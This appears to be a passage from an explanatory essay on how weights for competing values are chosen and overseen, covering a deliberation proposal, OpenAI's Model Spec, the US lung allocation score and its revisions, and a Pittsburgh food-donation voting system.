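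### Who chooses the measures, and what facilitators can do

Participants would set ranges for four measures that Zaghouani has already chosen. None of them measures whether a statement is true, affordable or well argued, so a statement could cover every cluster and win wide support while promising a tram line that the city can't pay for. The choice of formula also affects which statement wins. If the program multiplied the scores instead of adding them, with the weights as exponents and 1 minus erasure as the fourth score, statement 1 would need more than 0.63 of the weight on endorsement to win, rather than 0.57.

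No procedure can put every such choice to a vote, because somebody has to design the vote. A more modest standard is that participants should be able to see the choices and change the important ones. They could add a measure of feasibility, or reject a measure that misrepresents them. That would make the constitution longer and the preparation slower. Who represents the participants would also matter more, and Zaghouani leaves that open.

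Facilitators would have a lot of power in this system. They would help negotiate the ranges, set the weights within them and settle unresolved disputes. They could also veto any output, but would have to give reasons. Suppose the constitution allows a weight of 0.3 to 0.65 on endorsement. A facilitator who has read both statements can follow the rules and still choose between them, because a weight of 0.55 produces statement 2 and a weight of 0.6 produces statement 1.

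One safeguard would be to publish the weights for each phase before the drafts exist. Another would be to calculate which statements can win under at least some of the permitted weights. This is easy, because the difference between two statements' scores is linear in the weights. If one statement wins at every corner of the permitted region, it also wins everywhere inside it. If different statements win at different corners, the group could vote on them directly, so the facilitator's choice of weights would no longer decide the outcome.

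Human facilitators already have considerable power in ordinary deliberations because they decide who speaks next and how to summarise what people said. They rarely record these decisions precisely enough for anyone to check their effect. Explicit weights could make this power easier to supervise, but only if people can see the weights and the alternatives.

### Whether the measured conflict is real

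A different criticism is that participants may be asked to settle a conflict that the measures created. Fazelpour (2024), in *Disciplining Deliberation*, examines trade-offs in predictive models between accuracy and fairness, and between accuracy and interpretability. Fazelpour gives three reasons to doubt the common assumption that such a trade-off reflects a conflict between the underlying values, and that the remaining task is to choose a point on the Pareto front, perhaps with public participation.

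A measure may not track the value it is meant to represent. One healthcare system used patients' spending to estimate how much care they needed. Spending was an especially poor guide for Black patients, so a model could predict spending accurately and still be unfair. Measuring need better can improve both fairness and accuracy in predicting need. Similarly, if the endorsement model in a deliberation was trained on few examples from a minority, it may underestimate how much that minority would support an inclusive statement. Endorsement and diversity would then appear to conflict more than they do, and the right response would be to collect better data before negotiating the weights.

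A model is also usually one part of a larger process. A less accurate model can lead to better decisions if the experts who use it understand when to trust it. Similarly, a draft with low predicted endorsement might be the most useful one to discuss, because it shows the group where its members disagree.

Finally, a trade-off can change over time. Fazelpour cites research in which greater diversity can reduce the performance of a very homogeneous workplace team but improve that of one that is already somewhat diverse. Short-term gains can also backfire. Lending to more people from a disadvantaged group may look fairer at first, but if many of them cannot repay, the defaults damage their credit and widen the gap. A single score for each draft can't capture either effect. Changing the weights by phase can account for some of this, but only if the facilitators correctly predict how the discussion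 will develop.

Fazelpour thinks formal trade-offs can still be useful for finding faults in the measures. For Zaghouani's proposal, this means that a constitution should let participants question how the system computes diversity and endorsement, as well as how much each counts.

Precision can also make agreement harder. Fazelpour notes that organisations sometimes keep a goal vague on purpose so that people with different interests can accept it. A committee may agree to look for a "good applicant" even though its members mean different things by that, but they might never agree if they had to put a weight on every quality. Participation can also delay a decision, weaken a group's cohesion or lead to a worse choice. A group that could easily agree on statement 2 might spend its time arguing over whether endorsement deserves a weight of 0.4 or 0.5.

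### How OpenAI sets trade-offs now

Developers at AI companies normally decide such trade-offs. OpenAI publishes many of its decisions in the Model Spec, a description of how it wants its models to behave. On October 29, 2026, it reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

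The Spec has no numerical weights and relies mainly on a chain of command, which ranks instructions by authority. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec, sets the boundaries and trains models to respect them. Developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by OpenAI and the developer. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) reports that most rules are defaults that developers and users can change, with firm limits only where people need protection.

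OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) distinguishes defaults that users can override from hard safety boundaries that no user or developer instruction can change. A user who asks the model to roast them can override its default against abuse, but a user who asks for help making a bomb runs into a hard boundary. Like a deliberation constitution, the Spec allows adjustment within limits, but its hard boundaries work like limits on outcomes rather than ranges for weights.

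The main difference is who approves the limits. According to OpenAI's March post, any employee can propose changes, and staff from many departments approve the final text. Members of the public can comment, and OpenAI has made many changes in response. With the October version, it again asked people where they disagree with the balance. The public has no vote, whereas representatives of Zaghouani's participants would sign the constitution.

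OpenAI does agree with Zaghouani that a model should not settle these questions by itself. Its March post argues that intelligence alone can't determine the right trade-off between values, and that a bare instruction to be "helpful and safe" would leave every disputed boundary to the model. The October text, quoted at length in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), warns against a model that privately decides "what future society should choose". The model may point out consequences a user has overlooked, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as the user's actual decision.

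The March post also reports that OpenAI's staff often reached real consensus once they had written down a trade-off precisely. That is some evidence against Fazelpour's worry about precision, though people at the same company probably have more in common than participants in a public dispute.

A written rule can still leave the hardest trade-offs unresolved. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, points out that the five values often conflict, and criticises many of the new examples because their answers are too obvious to help with difficult cases. In those cases, the balance depends on OpenAI's training and the model's own judgement, and people outside the company have no explicit weight to inspect or dispute. OpenAI also acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec, so agreeing on a rule would not guarantee that the models follow it.

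## Two allocation systems whose weights were set with the people affected

Zaghouani's proposal has no results yet, but people have already tried similar processes on two systems that share out scarce goods. One ranks patients for donated lungs in the United States, and the other matches surplus food to charities in Pittsburgh. Neither is a language model, so they provide evidence about how people choose weights, not about how well a model would follow them.

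### A weighted sum for lungs

Since March 9, 2023, a weighted sum called the composite allocation score has determined the order in which US patients get offers of donated lungs. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) writes the rules under federal oversight. The old rules sorted candidates into 36 classes by age, blood type and distance, and ranked each class above the next. A very sick patient 251 nautical miles from the donor could therefore rank below a healthier one at 249.

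In the new system, an attribute's weight is the most points a candidate can get for it. A rating scale then determines how many of those points each candidate gets. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) gives the current formulas. The two largest are

urgency points = 23.61 × (25^(1 − a/365) − 1) / 24

outcome points = 23.61 × b / 1,826

where a is the number of days the candidate would be expected to live in the next year without a transplant, and b is the number expected in the first five years after one.

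Suppose lungs become available from a donor with type O blood, which suits recipients of every blood type. Rosa has type O blood, is listed at a hospital 700 nautical miles away and has an a of 250. Karl has type A blood, is 40 miles away and has an a of 320. Both have a b of 1,400.

| Attribute | Weight, 2023 | Weight since May 2026 | Rosa | Karl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency (survival without a transplant) | 25 | 23.61 | 1.73 | 0.48 |
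| Survival after a transplant | 25 | 23.61 | 18.10 | 18.10 |
| Blood type | 5 | 4.72 | 4.72 | 0.29 |
| Antibodies that rule out donors | 5 | 4.72 | 0 | 0 |
| Unusual height | 5 | 4.72 | 0 | 0 |
| Under 18 when listed | 20 | 18.89 | 0 | 0 |
| Earlier living organ donation | 5 | 4.72 | 0 | 0 |
| Placement efficiency (closeness to the donor) | 10 | 15 | 8.25 | 14.76 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 32.80 | 33.63 |

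Karl gets the first offer. But OPTN has changed the rules twice, and the order of these two patients changes each time.

| Rules in force from | Rosa | Karl |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 29.36 | 29.71 |
| September 2023 | 33.90 | 29.97 |
| May 2026 | 32.80 | 33.63 |

### What 196 people wanted

OPTN's lung committee, made up mostly of transplant specialists, wanted to know how other people would weigh the attributes. In 2020 it ran a public exercise using the analytic hierarchy process, a method from the 1970s that derives weights from pairwise comparisons. For each pair of attributes, participants judge which is more important and by how much. With six attributes, there are 15 pairs.

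Suppose someone considers urgency twice as important as biology and four times as important as efficiency, and biology twice as important as efficiency. The weights then have the ratio 4 to 2 to 1, or 57%, 29% and 14%. Real answers are rarely this consistent, so the method computes the weights that fit them best.

*Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (Miller and Alcorn, 2021) describes the results for OPTN's board. For comparison, analysts had estimated the weights implicit in the old rules from how those rules ranked patients. The committee had also done the exercise itself, and its answers are in the minutes (OPTN, 2020).

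| | Old rules | Committee's answers | Public exercise | Rules of 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on placement efficiency | 81% | 9% | 10% | 10% |
| Weight on being under 18 | 4% | 26% | 22% | 20% |
| Urgency compared with survival after a transplant | 67 to 33 | 75 to 25 | About equal in several groups | 50 to 50 |

The public and the committee agreed that distance had counted for far too much, but they disagreed about how much survival after a transplant should count. Every group of participants gave survival at least 44% of the combined weight of survival and urgency, while the committee gave it 25%. The final rules follow the public on this point.

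Simulations also supported equal weights, but not on every measure. With 10% of the weight on efficiency, there were 260 deaths on the waiting list under equal weights and 231 under a two-to-one ratio in favour of urgency, compared with 435 under the old rules. Equal weights did better on survival before and after transplant combined, so the choice depended on which deaths and years of life to count.

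Participants put about 12% of the weight on having donated an organ, but the committee chose 5%. It reasoned that living donors very rarely need a lung and that a higher weight would mean lowering the weight of another attribute. For children, it checked the public's figure against simulations, which showed that weights above 20% did little more to improve children's transplant rates.

The briefing also puts the public's weight on biology, meaning blood type, antibodies and height, at about 40%. That can't be right, because the weights it reports for the other attributes already add up to about 90%. The committee simulated a version with 40% on biology but chose 15%, so the mistake probably did little harm.

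### Who answered, and what they thought they were weighing

Of the 196 participants, 44% worked at transplant hospitals and 31% were patients, a category that included relatives and donors. Two thirds of the patients had already received a transplant or were related to someone who had. Only about ten participants were waiting for a transplant or had a relative who was. Many of the patients lived near Washington, D.C., because a committee member there had encouraged them to take part. OPTN's staff replied that informed participation mattered more than a large sample.

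The groups had different priorities. Staff of organ procurement organisations, which recover organs and offer them to hospitals, gave more weight to efficiency and living donors than other groups did, and ranked biology last. The overall weights therefore depended partly on how many people from each group answered.

The participants were probably not all weighing the same thing, either. The score was going to count survival only in the first year after a transplant, but someone at the committee's meeting suggested that participants had been thinking of the longer term. Participants' comments supported this, and the committee later extended the period to five years. About 90% of recipients survive the first year, so a one-year measure would have barely distinguished between candidates.

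The rating scales created a bigger gap between the weights and their effects. The exercise asked about importance in general, without the ranges that swing weighting would have specified. Lyden, Valapour and colleagues (2025) give the spread of expected survival among adult candidates in *Impact of the lung allocation system score modification by blood type*. From their figures, the typical candidate gets about 0.4 of the 25 urgency points, and a difference of one standard deviation in survival after a transplant is worth about 1.4 points. Candidates under 18 get 20 points for their age, and adults get none. Participants gave children and survival similar weights, but a child's points outweigh almost any difference in expected survival between two candidates.

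OPTN addressed this problem with an interactive tool on its website that let anyone change the weights and scales and see how sample patients moved up or down the list. Those movements are much closer to what people need to know than a percentage is, though participants in the exercise had to judge importance first.

### The mistake about blood type

Early results were mostly good. Chicago Tribune's *Error in new lung transplant algorithm harmed sick and dying patients* (2024) reports that lung transplants rose by 11.2% in the first six months and that fewer candidates died waiting. A later study, described in ConsultantLive's *Lung Transplant Waitlist Outcomes Improved After 2023 Allocation System Change*, also found better outcomes on the waiting list, especially for the sickest patients. As expected, lungs travelled further, with the median distance rising from 193 to 344 nautical miles,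 according to OPTN's *Early Lung Monitoring Report Shows Increase in Transplants*.

But transplants for people with type O blood fell from 308 to 276 in the first three months, although the simulations had predicted that their transplant rate would rise. These patients can accept lungs only from type O donors, while patients of any blood type can receive type O lungs. The simulations had let type O patients receive lungs from donors of any type, so they greatly overestimated these patients' chances of a transplant.

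The harm came through the rating scale. The committee had put blood type, antibodies and height on one steep curve, which gives most of its points to people who match very few donors:

share of points = (100^p − 1) / 99

Here p is the proportion of donors who are incompatible. For type O it is about one half, which gives 9% of the points, or 0.45 out of 5. A linear scale would have given 2.5. Blood type had a stated weight of 5%, but the largest advantage anyone could get from it was less than half a point.

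The committee made a value judgement when it chose the steepness of the curve, although Miller and Alcorn had argued in their briefing that a common curve turns an ethical question into one of "objective and measurable medical criteria". The proportion of incompatible donors is a medical fact, but the steepness determines how many points someone gets for matching half of all donors.

OPTN changed the scale on September 27, 2023, so that type O patients get all 5 points, but kept the weight at 5%. The new scale moved Rosa ahead of Karl. Lyden and colleagues compared similar periods before and after the correction and found that the transplant rate for type O patients rose by 29%, though it was still the lowest of any blood type.

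They also estimated what would have happened if the corrected scale had applied from the start. About 58 more transplants would have gone to type O patients, and 4.6 fewer of them would have died waiting. But about 4.8 more patients with types A and B would have died, so total deaths would have been almost the same. In this exploratory estimate, the correction moves risk from type O patients to those with types A and B, so the case for it rests on fairness between blood types.

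Tall candidates had been receiving transplants faster than short ones, and the correction also narrowed this gap, although nobody had changed the points for height. Lyden and colleagues note that changing one attribute in a combined score affects the priority of all the others, sometimes in unexpected ways.

The revision process worked fairly well. Routine monitoring found the problem within about four months, and OPTN fixed it less than three months later, after taking public comments. OPTN was less open about the error's effects and cause. It estimated that type O patients had received about 35 fewer transplants than expected in the first three months, while a University of Colorado team put the loss from the error at 138 transplants. The American Society of Transplant Surgeons complained that OPTN had hidden the error "in plain sight" in the middle of a report. OPTN refused to publish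 its analysis of the cause, saying that confidentiality encourages candour.

### A change that the committee opposed

The second revision was about distance. Organ procurement organisations sometimes skip people on the list, for example to place a lung before it becomes unusable. In October 2025, the federal agency that oversees OPTN reported that this had become more common since the new score was introduced. About 15% of lungs were allocated out of sequence in 2024. The agency's argument has some merit, because a carefully chosen score doesn't help patients whom the organisations skip.

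The proposed remedy was to put more weight on efficiency, so that fewer distant hospitals would appear near the top of the list. The lung committee was unconvinced, according to minutes from OPTN (2025). Skipping had already declined in recent months. Simulations of the change suggested slightly lower transplant rates for children and very short candidates, and slightly more deaths on the waiting list, though the increase in deaths was within the margin of error. A patient representative asked for a monitoring period before any permanent change.

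Twelve members voted to leave the score unchanged for now. The vice chair then asked which option they would pick if they had to, and nine chose a weight of 15% with a new distance scale, while three abstained. Three days later the board adopted that option as an emergency measure, by 30 votes to 2.

The increase in the weight on distance, from 10% to 15%, explains only part of the effect. Karl's shorter distance gave him 2.1 points more than Rosa under the earlier rules and gives him 6.5 more under the new ones. Raising the weight alone would have increased that advantage to only 3.1 points, and Rosa would have stayed ahead. The rest comes from the new rating scale for distance, which falls steeply between 400 and 1,000 miles. In both revisions, the order of these two patients changed because of a rating scale, and rating scales get much less attention than the weights.

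Emergency measures at OPTN take effect before public comment. This one began on May 7, 2026, almost six months after the vote, and expires after a year unless the board adopts it permanently. In a February 2026 letter, reproduced in Lung Transplant Foundation's *Understanding Recent Lung Allocation Policy Updates*, patient groups asked why the board had overridden the committee and whether the public would have a say. By the last weeks of the comment period, nearly 350 people had sent comments through the foundation's website. Many who wrote on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* page used the foundation's template, so the count is a measure of how many people objected, but the comments contain few separate arguments. One commenter, whose sister was a small woman waiting for a second transplant, added her own fear that the change would make a match even harder to find.

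The 2020 public exercise influenced the first set of weights but gave participants no authority over later ones. The board could move five points to efficiency without repeating the exercise, although participants had given efficiency a weight of 10%. The expiry date is a useful safeguard because it forces the board to decide again.

### Food deliveries decided by a vote of models

For *WeBuildAI* (2019), Min Kyung Lee, Daniel Kusbit and colleagues worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh non-profit whose volunteers carry surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations such as shelters and food pantries. Staff had to decide which organisation should get each donation. Choosing a nearby organisation saves the volunteer time, but a more distant one may serve poorer people.

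Each participant built a separate model rather than agreeing with the others on one set of weights. About two dozen people took part, drawn from the non-profit's donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff. The researchers first interviewed them and drew up a list of factors, including travel time, the size of the organisation, local poverty, access to food shops and the time since the last delivery.

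Participants then compared pairs of possible recipients and chose which should get a donation. A program fitted a weighted sum to each person's choices, much as a reward model learns from comparisons. Participants also wrote their own scoring rules, giving points to each factor. Finally, they saw both models, compared the models' decisions and picked the one that represented them better. The lung exercise did not include this last step, so people gave judgements without having to approve the resulting weights.

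When a donation arrives, every model ranks all the eligible organisations, and the Borda count combines the rankings. If there are three organisations, the one a model ranks first gets 2 points, the second gets 1 and the third gets none. The organisations with the most points go on a shortlist, and a member of staff makes the final choice.

The groups do not have equal votes. The researchers asked participants how much say each group should have and averaged the answers. Staff got 46%, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. Participants outside the staff largely accepted this because the staff see the whole operation.

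These shares can determine where the food goes. Suppose the models within each group agree, and the choice is between a distant shelter in a poor area, a pantry at a medium distance and a nearby club.

| Group | Share of the vote | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 46% | Shelter | Pantry | Club |
| Recipient organisations | 24% | Shelter | Pantry | Club |
| Volunteers | 19% | Pantry | Club | Shelter |
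| Donors | 11% | Pantry | Club | Shelter |

The shelter gets 0.70 × 2 = 1.40 points and the pantry gets 0.70 × 1 + 0.30 × 2 = 1.30, so the shelter wins. If each group had a quarter of the vote, the pantry would win by 1.50 to 1.00. Participants no longer have to agree on how much distance counts relative to poverty, but they do have to agree on a set of weights for the groups.

Like pooled reward models, this method ignores how strongly people feel. A volunteer's mild preference for a shorter drive moves an organisation up as many places as a shelter's judgement that people will otherwise go hungry. But each person's model is still separate and open to inspection.

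The researchers simulated the combined system on past donations. Compared with the staff's actual decisions, it sent more food to areas with higher poverty and poorer access to food, without making trips longer on average. The simulation doesn't show whether volunteers would have accepted the trips or whether the food suited the people who got it. The comparison also somewhat favours the system, because it measures outcomes that participants had deliberately built into their models, while staff made quick decisions under practical constraints.

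The evidence about understanding is more encouraging than in the lung case. Participants generally felt that their models represented their beliefs, and building the models made them more aware of how such a system works. Some saw trade-offs they had not considered. Staff also found inconsistencies in how they had been making decisions. But participants gave several sessions of their time, and a process that demanding would be hard to repeat with thousands of people.

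The people who eat the food had no group of their own. Recipient organisations spoke for them, and those organisations' interest in regular deliveries may differ from their clients' interests. The researchers also chose the type of model and the voting rule. Revision is easier than with a single agreed set of weights, because a participant who changes their mind can retrain their own model without reopening the whole agreement. But unless someone checks with participants, the old models keep voting on behalf of people who have left or changed their views.

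### Asking the public about language models

With language models, it may be easier to ask people about answers than about weights. For *Collective alignment*, published in August 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world to rank model responses to prompts on contested subjects. It compared their preferences with its Model Spec, found broad agreement and changed the Spec in some places where they differed. Participants did not have to turn their values into percentages, which avoids much of the confusion in the lung exercise. But they had no vote on the changes, and OpenAI decided which disagreements to act on.
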